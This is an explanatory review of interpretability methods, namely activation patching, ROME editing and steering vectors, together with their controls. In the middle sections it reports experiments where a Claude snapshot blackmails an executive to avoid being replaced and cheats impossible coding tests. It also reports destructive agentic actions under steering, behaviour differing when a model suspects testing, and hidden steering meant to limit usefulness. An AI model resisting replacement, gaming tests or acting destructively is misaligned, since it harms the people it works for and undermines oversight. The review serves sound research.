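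The backup heads appeared when the researchers removed all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They then chose the eight other heads with the largest direct effects, using a threshold they admit was arbitrary. Four of these resemble name movers, two copy both names equally, and two mainly attend to "John". The negative heads also opposed the right answer less after the removal, and one began to support it. The researchers speculate that negative heads normally hedge the model's predictions, which would limit its loss when it is wrong.

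### How complete is the circuit?

Wang and colleagues defined three criteria for evaluating the circuit. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model, and F(C) the average logit difference when the output of every head outside the circuit is replaced with its average over the three-name sentences.

**Faithfulness** requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the original 3.56.

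**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when the same heads are removed from both. For every subset K of the circuit, the difference between F(C without K) and F(M without K) should be small. It was small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. But a search that added heads to K one at a time to maximize the difference found subsets with a difference of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. So the model must have other ways to do the task that the circuit leaves out.

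**Minimality** requires that for each head v, there is a set K of other heads such that removing v as well as K changes the result compared with removing K alone. All 26 heads passed, but a change of only 1 percent of the original logit difference was enough to pass. Removing two of the backup heads lowered the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41, and this was after many other heads had already been removed.

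Faithfulness was the least informative of the three. A reduced circuit of 13 heads, without any backup or negative heads, had a gap of 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. The effects of leaving out heads that support the answer and heads that oppose it can cancel out. The reduced circuit did clearly worse on completeness when whole classes of heads were missing.

The 87 percent was measured with the MLPs intact, so it also doesn't mean that the 26 heads do the task alone. Removing every MLP except the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The researchers left the role of the MLPs to future work and didn't find out how the induction heads produce a position signal.

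The circuit did lead to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names occur twice. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised how often the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7 to 23.4 percent. Adding the same sentence about John lowered it to 0.4 percent, so the extra text wasn't the cause. Wang and colleagues concede that one could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

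### Causal tracing and the dispute over editing

Patching also became the main evidence for a claim about where models store facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". In a method they called causal tracing, they corrupted the run by adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". Then they restored the clean residual stream at one position and one layer, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

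In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the stream at the last token of the subject, in layer 15 of 48, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

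Meng and colleagues then restored the residual stream but kept that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers now had almost no effect, while restoring higher layers worked nearly as well as before. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject and that attention later copies those facts to the end of the prompt.

They tested this by changing a fact. Their method, ROME, treats an MLP's output matrix W as a store that returns a value for each key. The key k is the vector of neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle", and v is an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris". The new matrix is

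W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C describes how keys usually vary. Multiplying out gives W′k = v, so the edited layer returns exactly the new value for this key, and the term C⁻¹ keeps the disturbance to other keys small. On a standard test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6 percent, so success on this measure doesn't by itself support the account of how the layer stores facts.

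If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers with the strongest traces. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction on individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found essentially no relationship between trace strength and edit success. The choice of layer strongly affected how well an edit worked, but the trace did not help predict the best layer. Tracing was informative in one of the several variants of the editing task they tried, but there it explained only about 3 percent more of the variance in edit success than the choice of layer alone.

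The traces still measure where restoring information about the subject helps. But an edit adds a strong new signal, which later layers may use wherever it enters the residual stream. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact, and a strong trace doesn't reliably indicate which layer to edit.

### The subspace illusion

So far, each patch has replaced the whole output of a head or layer. A researcher who thinks that a single direction v carries the information can patch only that direction:

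h_new = h + ((h_source − h) · v) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that such a patch can succeed even when the model doesn't normally use the direction. A network with three hidden neurons illustrates this. For an input x, the neurons have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 2 × (second neuron) + (third neuron). The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Changing the second neuron would change the output, but its value is always zero. The output therefore depends on x only through the third neuron.

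Suppose we now patch from a run with x = 6 into a run with x = 2, along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden values differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along v is (2, 2, 0). The new hidden values are (2, 0, 2) + (2, 2, 0) = (4, 2, 2). The output is 2 × 2 + 2 = 6, the same as for x = 6, even though v doesn't include the third neuron. The patch has used the difference in the first neuron to activate the second, a dormant pathway that the network never uses on its own.

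Patching either of the first two neurons alone would have changed nothing. One check is therefore to split v into the part that later weights map to zero and the rest, then patch only the rest. If the effect disappears, the direction is suspect. Patching all three neurons together would also have avoided the problem, because the second would have stayed at zero.

Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, and in factual recall. They also connected the illusion to ROME, whose edits can activate a dormant pathway in the same way. This would explain why edits succeed in layers that tracing doesn't single out. They didn't reject the method altogether, and gave an example from the indirect-object circuit in which patching a direction works as intended.

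Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They showed that the formal definition of an illusion also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations, so the proposed test can reject good directions. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

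The reply casts more doubt on the test than on the warning. The three-neuron network proves that patching can produce the right output through the wrong pathway. The risk is greatest when a researcher trains a direction to produce the largest possible effect, because training will favour a dormant pathway if that gives the best score. It is not yet known how often this happens in large models.

### Patching reasoning that takes many steps

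The studies above patch activations on prompts that call for a one-word answer. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir applied the method to models that write out their reasoning before answering, in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (August 2026). They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, 32 mathematical word problems. It solved 65.6 percent when the prompt contained an example with written-out reasoning, and 31.3 percent when the example contained only the answer.

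The run with reasoning was the clean run. The two runs had different lengths, so their positions didn't correspond. The researchers instead took a head's output at each word of the reasoning in turn and inserted it into the other run right after "The answer is". No single head shifted the answer much, so they grouped the words by part of speech, chose the three most effective heads for each group, and patched all the chosen heads together.

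They compared this with two controls. One used activations from the reasoning on a different problem. The other used random numbers as activations and selected the heads again. The table gives the average recovery, based on the correct token's lead over the highest-scoring other token, and the average distance between the patched and clean output distributions. Without a patch, the average distance from the clean distribution was 0.387.

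| Source of the activations | Recovery | Distance from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on the same problem | 0.178 | 0.242 |
| Reasoning on another problem | 0.096 | 0.259 |
| Random numbers | −0.003 | 0.402 |

The random control makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of sensitive heads would produce the same effect. It isn't perfectly matched, because the search with real activations could choose among many words for each head, while the random search had only one vector per head. The control that used activations from the wrong problem is more informative. Those activations achieved 88 percent of the reduction in distance but only about half of the recovery, so much of what the patch transfers seems to be general, such as a tendency to produce a certain kind of answer, rather than the solution to the specific problem.

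Dura and colleagues also set the selected heads to zero while the model reasoned. Accuracy fell from 65.6 percent to zero, whereas zeroing an equal number of random heads reduced it to 37.5 percent. But when they zeroed the heads that had responded best to *random* activations, accuracy fell to 12.5 percent, which is only four more correct answers out of 32 than with the selected heads. The selection may therefore partly pick out heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. Some of the failures had little to do with arithmetic, since the model lost the phrase "The answer is" or mixed in material from the example. The researchers therefore describe the heads as supporting reasoning and don't claim to have found a circuit that only reasons.

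## Addition: steering a model with activation vectors

Steering adds a vector that a researcher has constructed, at any strength, whereas patching inserts values the model computed on another input. Steering can push a model into states that no prompt produces. This makes it a powerful way to change behaviour, but its results are harder to interpret as evidence about how the model normally works.

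### How to make and add a vector

The usual method is the difference of means, which can also serve as a simple probe. The researcher computes it at one layer, from prompts that have a property and prompts that have its opposite:

v = mean of h (with the property) − mean of h (with the opposite)

While the model processes a new prompt, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector's direction to the residual stream:

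h′ = h + α · v / |v|

A positive α should strengthen the property and a negative α should weaken it. Suppose activations have only two entries. Two angry messages give (4, 5) and (6, 3), and two calm ones give (1, 1) and (3, −1). The averages are (5, 4) and (2, 0), and their difference is v = (3, 4), which has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). A new message with the activation (1, 2) has a projection of 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 on this direction. Adding the direction with α = 2 changes the activation to (2.2, 3.6), whose projection is 4.2. The part of the activation at right angles to v stays the same.

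With α = 20, the projection would be 22.2, compared with 6.4 for the angriest of the four messages. Later layers would receive an input unlike any in training. Researchers therefore often express α as a fraction of the residual stream's typical length at that layer.

Researchers also have to choose the layer where they add the vector. A very early layer may not represent the concept yet, and a very late one leaves little computation for the vector to influence. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, note that the difference of means requires an exhaustive search for the best layer. Researchers can add the vector at every token, only in the model's reply, or only at the words whose representation they want to change.

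Cyberey and colleagues use a variant of the formula to test whether decisions such as credit scores depend on concepts such as gender. They first remove the activation's existing component along v, then add a chosen amount. In the example, plain addition with α = 2 moves a projection of 2.2 to 4.2 and one of 6.4 to 8.4. The variant sets both to the same value, so the effects on different applicants can be compared.

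### From "Love" minus "Hate" to character traits

Turner and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They made each vector from a single pair of short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and showed that adding it to a model's activations changed the text the model wrote. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2024), Rimsky and colleagues averaged over many contrast pairs, which cancels much of what is specific to any one pair. The behaviours they steered included sycophancy.

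Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction largely controls whether the chat models they studied refuse a request. Removing this direction from the models' activations made them refuse far less often, and adding it made them refuse even harmless requests.

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the construction of activation vectors for character traits, including sycophancy, "evil" and a tendency to make up facts. From a short description of a trait, a language model writes instructions that encourage it, instructions that discourage it, and questions that could reveal it. The model being studied answers the questions under each kind of instruction, and the vector is the difference between its average activations on the two sets of answers. Adding the vector made the trait more pronounced. Fine-tuning that gave a model one of these traits also moved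 its activations along the matching vector. Adding the vector during fine-tuning limited this change, presumably because it already supplied the shift that training would otherwise have produced by changing the weights. Since the two sets of answers come from opposite instructions, the vector may partly represent the instruction, as some deception probes seem to.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

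*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed steering study of a large commercial model. The researchers chose 171 words for emotions, such as "afraid" and "worthless". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, about a character who felt the emotion. The stories could not contain the word or its direct synonyms. The researchers averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token on, then over all 1,200 stories for each emotion. An emotion such as "nostalgic" has no obvious opposite to subtract, so they subtracted the average over all 171 emotions.

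The resulting vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the directions that accounted for half the variance in those activations, and removed these directions from every emotion vector.

Several tests suggest that the vectors represent more than particular words. When a user wrote about taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels, although only the number in the prompt changed. Steering with a vector also made the model describe an unspecified "he" as feeling the matching emotion. When the researchers asked "What just happened?", the steered model replied that the conversation had only just begun, rather than recounting events from the stories. The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, whoever it belongs to.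 The researchers also looked for a representation of a character's lasting emotional state but found nothing convincing. Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the model feels anything.

They first tested how the vectors influenced stated preferences. They had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities and used its choices to calculate an Elo score, a rating used in chess, for each activity. They then added a vector to the words describing half of the activities. "Blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering closely followed how strongly each vector's activation had correlated with preference before steering (r = 0.85).

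The researchers added these vectors at a strength of 0.5, or half the typical length of the residual stream, which is a large amount. In a separate check, they asked the steered model to describe the activities. With the "blissful" vector at 0.3, it called defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the change in preference may therefore have occurred because the model could no longer identify the activities it was choosing between.

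### Desperation, blackmail and reward hacking

The blackmail experiment used much weaker steering. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers used an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone.

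Without steering, the snapshot blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72 percent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. Adding the "calm" vector also lowered the rate to zero, while subtracting it raised the rate to 66 percent. These figures come from one scenario, although Anthropic's shorter account, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), gives 22 percent as the rate across a suite of scenarios.

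The effects of other emotions suggest that not every push towards negative feeling would do the same. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Subtracting "nervous" increased it, and the model then expressed few moral doubts. Adding "angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025 and reduced it after that, because at higher strengths Alex told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Strongly subtracting "calm" often had the same result. Graders did not count this as blackmail, so a falling blackmail rate did not always mean better behaviour.

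Sofroniew and colleagues also steered the model on seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. The model can report this or cheat, for instance by writing code that works only for the test cases, which developers call reward hacking. As the strength of "desperate" rose from −0.1 to +0.1, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 to about 70 percent. Over the same range of "calm", it fell from about 65 to about 10 percent. On one task, adding up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time, the model cheated in 30 percent of unsteered trials and in all trials with "desperate" at 0.05. In one example of cheating with "desperate" added, the model's written reasoning showed no sign of desperation. When the researchers subtracted "calm" instead, its output included text in capitals and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat.

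The same vectors affect how the model responds to pressure from users. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, even though "calm" also reduced blackmail and cheating. Subtracting these vectors made it less sycophantic but harsher.

The blackmail experiment used other meaningful vectors as comparisons, not random ones. The closest to a matched control were the "deflection" vectors, which the researchers built from dialogues in which a speaker hides an emotion. These had little or no effect on blackmail. This makes it less likely that any vector derived from emotional text would affect blackmail in this scenario, but it doesn't show how much effect a random vector of the same size would have.

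### What replications on open models found

*Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) repeated the first part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B, with all 171 emotions and the same number of stories. The vectors could be interpreted in much the same way. In 9 of 12 short scenarios that implied an emotion without naming it, the matching vector was the most active of the 12 tested. For 139 of the 171 emotions, activation correlated at least moderately with the model's preferences (|r| above 0.3).

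The steering result did not replicate in Llama. Adding the "content" vector to activities lowered their Elo scores by 4.6 points, adding "hostile" raised them by 0.7, and only 3 of 35 emotions had an effect in the expected direction. Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's safety training, suggesting that positive emotions make the model reject unsafe activities so strongly that the average falls. Hong also points out that Llama's Elo scores cover a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, but the shift was about 46 times smaller, so the narrower range explains only part of the difference.

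The choice of layer may explain more, because a layer where a concept is easy to read may be a poor place to change it. Hong steered at a single layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth at which Sofroniew and colleagues took most of their readings. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered preferences, they used several middle layers, and steering had a strong effect only there, even though the vectors correlated with preference about as well at other depths.

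*Gemotions*, a replication on Google's Gemma 4 31B, included the blackmail scenario. As in Claude, the main axis of variation among the emotion vectors ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. The table compares the blackmail rates at a strength of 0.05.

| Steering | Claude Sonnet 4.5, early snapshot (%) | Gemma 4 31B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 86 |
| "Desperate" added | 72 | 89 |
| "Calm" added | 0 | 82 |
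| "Calm" subtracted | 66 | 91 |

In both models, blackmail became more common when "desperate" was added or "calm" was subtracted, and less common when "calm" was added. *Gemotions* presents this as proof of a causal influence in Gemma. But with 100 trials per condition, the 9-point difference between the highest and lowest rates has a standard error of almost 5 points, so it could be due to chance. The high base rate left little room for an increase, but it can't explain why adding "calm" didn't lower the rate much. Neither replication shows that emotion vectors control the behaviour of these open models as they do in Claude.

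### Dose-response curves, sign flips and random vectors

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) includes more of the checks that a steering result needs. It compares how six models respond to awkward requests, such as one for a message with an unkind premise. Llama-3.3-70B responded to 42 of 100 such requests with a clarifying question instead of an answer. Jalal-Kamali computed a vector from 50 of the requests, using the activations at the last token of the prompt, halfway through the model. The vector was the average for the requests where the model asked a question minus the average for those it answered. Jalal-Kamali then added this vector at every token position while the model responded to the other 50 requests.

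| Strength α | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions (%) | 0 | 4 | 16 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 86 |

A dose-response curve measures the behaviour at several steering strengths. A single large dose might change behaviour only by damaging the model, but this is less likely if the effect appears at small doses and grows steadily. The curve also shows where steering stops working as intended, as with "angry" in the blackmail scenario. Here the largest dose was about as long as the residual stream, which had a median length of 12.1, but the model's text stayed fluent and relevant.

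The curve also shows that adding the vector made clarifying questions more common and subtracting it made them rarer. This sign flip is good evidence that the direction itself matters, because general damage to the model, if it changed the rate, would probably change it the same way in both cases. A sign flip is harder to observe when the base rate is close to 0 or 100 percent, because the rate can then move only one way.

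A random-vector control adds a vector of the same length as the constructed one, but in a random direction, at the same layer and positions. It measures how much the behaviour changes when any vector of that length is added. A single random vector could have an unusually large or small effect, so the control needs many. The researcher can then check how often a random vector works as well as the constructed one.

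Jalal-Kamali ran a random control for removal but not for addition. Removing the constructed direction throughout the model reduced clarifying questions from 21 to 9 of 50 requests. Swapping the two halves of the data gave a drop from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction instead left 19 in the first case and 23 in the second. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because removing a single random direction barely changes an activation. Adding a random vector is a fairer test, since its length can match the constructed vector's exactly.

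None of these controls establishes what the vector represents. The requests that Llama questioned were also more ambiguous than the ones it answered. A probe on a much smaller model, which had written none of the responses, predicted with 72 percent accuracy which requests Llama would question, compared with 87 percent for a probe on Llama itself. The vector might therefore represent ambiguity in the request, which then leads Llama to ask a clarifying question. Testing the vector on pairs of equally ambiguous requests, where Llama answers one and questions the other, would help distinguish ambiguity from the decision to ask.

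### Steering on representations of being tested

Anthropic also uses steering in its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models. A model that recognises a safety test might behave better during the test than in real use, so the company suppresses representations of being tested and checks whether the model behaves worse.

For Claude Opus 4.6, this led to modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had little effect on other evaluations. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes two interpretations from the card. The model may be more likely to assist with misuse in real deployment than in tests. Or it may recognise misuse partly by suspecting that a request is a test, in which case that suspicion would also help prevent misuse in real deployment. thezvi adds that steering made the model mention being tested less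 often, but apparently did less to reduce its unspoken awareness. The effect on behaviour could therefore be small because much of the awareness remained.

The results for Claude Mythos Preview, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026), fit less well with the idea that awareness of being tested keeps a model well behaved. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an independent summary of the card, misaligned behaviour tended to be more common in the steering conditions where the model was more aware of being tested. This correlation is weak evidence about how awareness affects behaviour, because there were only six conditions and steering may have changed each separately.

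*Section 4b*, from the same summary, reports that adding emotion vectors for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made Mythos Preview more likely to take destructive actions while working as an agent. Vectors for frustration, paranoia and traits such as perfectionism made such actions less likely. The suggested reason is that positive emotions make the model deliberate less before it acts. In Sonnet 4.5, however, adding "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating. These results don't contradict each other, because the models and situations differ, but they rule out a general rule that calm makes models safer.

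Developers can also use steering to change a model's behaviour without trying to explain it. In June 2026, the system card for Claude Fable 5 listed steering vectors among several methods that Anthropic would use, without telling users, to make the model less useful for developing frontier AI models. Anthropic withdrew the hidden version of these restrictions within 48 hours after strong criticism, as thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

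### Why addition doesn't reveal the normal cause

Adding a vector shows that a model *can* produce a behaviour in response to it, but the model may normally produce that behaviour in a different way. Telling Alex in the prompt to be desperate might also increase blackmail, but that wouldn't show that desperation causes the blackmail in the 22 percent of trials without steering. A vector can also activate a pathway that the model rarely uses, as patching can with dormant pathways.

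A useful check is whether the vector is active when the behaviour occurs naturally. Sofroniew and colleagues ran six versions of the blackmail prompt 50 times each without steering. The "desperate" vector was more active, and the "calm" vector less active, on the versions that led to more blackmail. This fits their explanation, but six prompts are few, and a more threatening prompt could increase both the "desperate" vector's activity and blackmail without one causing the other. *Section 4b* describes a similar pattern in Mythos Preview, where positive emotion vectors were more active just before destructive actions in unsteered runs.

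The steering strength should also be within the range of readings that occur naturally. On the 64 activities, readings along the "blissful" vector ran from about −0.02 to 0.04, a range of about 0.06. If readings and steering strengths are on the same scale, the strength of 0.05 in the blackmail experiment is nearly as large as that whole range, and the strength of 0.5 in the preference experiment is more than eight times as large.

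Removing the direction is a more direct test of whether the model normally relies on it. Subtracting a fixed amount isn't equivalent to removing it, because subtraction can push the projection far below its usual values and suppress the behaviour in some new way. Jalal-Kamali's removal experiment is therefore better evidence about Llama's normal behaviour than the 86 percent in the dose-response table. It suggests that the direction contributes to most of the clarifying questions, though the model still asked some after the direction was removed.

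The same reasoning applies when a user asks "are you sure?". Adding the "loving" vector makes Sonnet 4.5 more sycophantic, but the model may normally give in for other reasons. If "loving" is part of the usual cause, it should become more active after the user's objection, especially in conversations where the model changes its answer. Resetting the projection onto "loving" to its level before the objection should then make the model keep more of its correct answers.

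## Why steering vectors work on some inputs and fail on others

Most steering results are averages over many prompts, and an average can rise even if the vector has the opposite effect on a large minority of them. In 2024, researchers found that such opposite effects are common.

### One vector, opposite effects

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested difference-of-means vectors on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. Most sets concern one trait, such as a preference for immediate rewards, and each question has one answer that fits the trait and one that doesn't. They added each vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, measured the logit difference between the two answers, and fitted a straight line whose slope they call steerability. A steerability of 2 means that adding the vector at strength 1 raises the logit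 difference by 2.

In several sets, the slope was negative for almost half the questions, so adding the vector made the model *less* likely to give the answer that fits the trait on those questions. Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training data so that the fitting answer was (A) as often as (B), but some vectors still worked much better when it was (B), and others when it was (A).

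How well steering worked depended more on the questions than on the model. Question sets that were easy to steer in Llama-2-7B-Chat were mostly also easy to steer in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat (rank correlation 0.77). Vectors usually carried over to prompts with added instructions for or against the trait. They tended to carry over slightly less well when the added instructions changed the unsteered model's behaviour, but this relationship was weak. Even a weak relationship is inconvenient for developers, who often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

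### Directional agreement and class separation

A steering vector v is the average of many differences Δᵢ, one for each contrast pair. Directional agreement measures how well the average represents the individual pairs:

agreement = average of cos(Δᵢ, v)

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In this invented example, every difference has length 5.

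| | Coherent set | Scattered set |
|---|---|---|
| Differences | (4, 3), (4, −3), (5, 0) | (3, 4), (3, −4), (−5, 0) |
| Steering vector | (4.33, 0) | (0.33, 0) |
| Cosines with the vector | 0.8, 0.8, 1 | 0.6, 0.6, −1 |
| Directional agreement | 0.87 | 0.07 |

The third difference in the scattered set points in the opposite direction to the vector, so steering a similar input would probably push it away from the trait. The scattered set's vector is also 13 times shorter, because the differences mostly cancel.

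Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025, posted online in February 2026), tested this explanation on 36 of the question sets. Braun made each vector from 250 contrast pairs, added it at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, and this share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across sets. Sets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions with the opposite effect, and both correlations were statistically significant.

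In the most steerable sets, the differences were on average about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable sets they were more than four times as long. If all differences in a set had the same length, agreement would be the inverse of this ratio, which is about 0.5 for the most steerable sets and less than 0.25 for the least steerable. The spread of lengths within a set, relative to their average, was similar across sets. Braun therefore attributes the failures to inconsistency in the differences' direction rather than in their length.

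Class separation measures how far apart the activations with and without the trait lie along the steering vector:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the averages of the two groups, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If both standard deviations are 2 instead, d′ is 1, and the AUROC is 0.76 for normally distributed groups. Like agreement, d′ correlated significantly with every measure of steering success.

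Agreement and average effect are linked partly because Braun added each vector at its own length, so a scattered set's shorter vector changes the model's activations less. This doesn't explain why more questions move the wrong way with scattered sets, since shortening a vector shouldn't reverse its effect.

High agreement also doesn't guarantee a better vector. Braun made vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, some of which instructed the model to show or avoid the trait. The instructions increased agreement, but no kind of prompt clearly steered better than the others. This is probably because the same instruction shifts every pair in the same way, even if the shift has little to do with the trait. Agreement is therefore more useful for comparing behaviours than for comparing kinds of prompt.

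### Which measures predict success

In September 2026, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the analysis to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion weights. They used 38 datasets, of which 26 concerned personality and attitudes, 5 truthfulness and 7 safety. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

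SNR = |v|² / (total variance with the trait + total variance without it)

They also tested two measures of the overall shape of the activations. Manifold capacity measures how easily the two groups can be separated after random projection to fewer dimensions. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the pair differences occupy. The table gives each measure's correlation with steerability and with a second quantity from an artificial test.

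| Measure | Correlation with steerability, range over six models | Correlation with recovery of the true direction, artificial data |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.42 |

When the data from all models were pooled, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, which corresponds to 58 percent of the variance. The correlation was still 0.74 when the researchers controlled for differences between datasets, and also when they separately controlled for differences between layers. Vector length again accounts for some of this, since |v|² is the numerator of the ratio and the researchers added v without rescaling it. But in five of the six models, the full ratio predicted steerability better than either its numerator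 or its denominator alone.

For the last column, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations as sums of many feature directions, including the target. They measured the cosine between the difference-of-means vector and the true target direction. The two best predictors in real models also correlated closely with this cosine. They were almost unrelated to how much the feature directions overlapped, and only modestly related to how many other features were active. This suggests that steering works when the vector is close to the right direction. However, the artificial data contain such a direction by design, so the test can't show that real behaviours have one.

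These measures apply to a whole dataset, not a single prompt. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tries to use a model's hidden states to predict whether steering will succeed on a given prompt, before the model finishes its answer. The paper cites several reports that a fixed steering strength is too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. Braun's evidence on lengths doesn't rule this out, because inputs with similar activations may need different strengths.

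### The choice of source activations

A vector also depends on which activations go into it. A common method is to average the activations from text that already shows the behaviour, such as answers full of emojis. Ye, Ran and colleagues (July 2026) compared this with other sources of activations in *Where Steering Signals Come From*. They steered three models with 7 to 9 billion weights towards 20 targets, such as mentioning cats, sounding angry, refusing, or giving nonsensical answers. A language model judged whether each answer showed the target and was still readable. The table gives the average success rate over the three models.

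| Text used to make the vector | Last token (%) | Average over tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question, no answer | 47.6 | 33.3 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8 | 42.6 |
| Answer only | 21.6 | 19.8 |

The best source for a steering vector was the last token before the answer, where the model has processed the instruction "answer in an emoji-heavy style" but hasn't produced any emojis. The emoji-heavy answers themselves were the worst source. The order varied somewhat between models, and in Qwen2.5-7B the average over instruction, question and answer did slightly better than the last token before the answer (52.7 against 50.6 percent). These results use the best layer and strength found in a search, so they overstate what a developer could expect from settings chosen in advance. When Ye and colleagues chose the settings on separate questions, the last token before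 the answer still beat the average over answers.

One proposed explanation for these results is that some activations prepare a behaviour while others record it. The two are hard to separate in style tasks, because a model partway through an emoji-heavy answer has already written emojis and is about to write more. In tasks such as giving the opposite of "big", the task is mostly finished once "small" appears. For these tasks, vectors taken from just before the answer steered the model far better than vectors taken from text that included the answer.

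The activation at the last token before the answer also carries information about the question and the chat format. To remove it, Ye and colleagues ran the model on the same final question and unfinished answer, without the instruction and examples that called for the target, and subtracted the resulting activation. They call this tail subtraction. With difference-of-means vectors, using tail subtraction instead of subtracting ordinary negative examples raised success from 60 to 86 percent in Gemma-2-9B, from 35 to 55 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 58 to 73 percent in Qwen2.5-7B.

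This is hard to reconcile with Braun's finding that the kind of training prompt made little difference, because some of Braun's vectors also came from the last token before an answer. But Braun measured shifts in the logits of two fixed answers at one layer and strength, while Ye and colleagues judged free text after searching for the best settings. A vector could do well on one test and poorly on the other.

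### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with the usual ways of changing a model's behaviour. It used two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, and tested 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with any rating of 0 scores 0.

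Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Difference-of-means vectors were among the best methods for detecting a concept but were less good at producing it. Sparse autoencoder latents did worse than difference-of-means vectors at both. ReFT-r1, introduced in the same paper, was the only steering method that came close to prompting and fine-tuning. It trains a single direction to both detect and produce the concept.

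The result for sparse autoencoders is less certain than the others. The concepts came from automatic labels of latents, so a latent with a wrong label would score badly even if it steered perfectly towards what it actually represents. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, based on AxBench ratings of the 9-billion-weight model with material from Stack Exchange forums.

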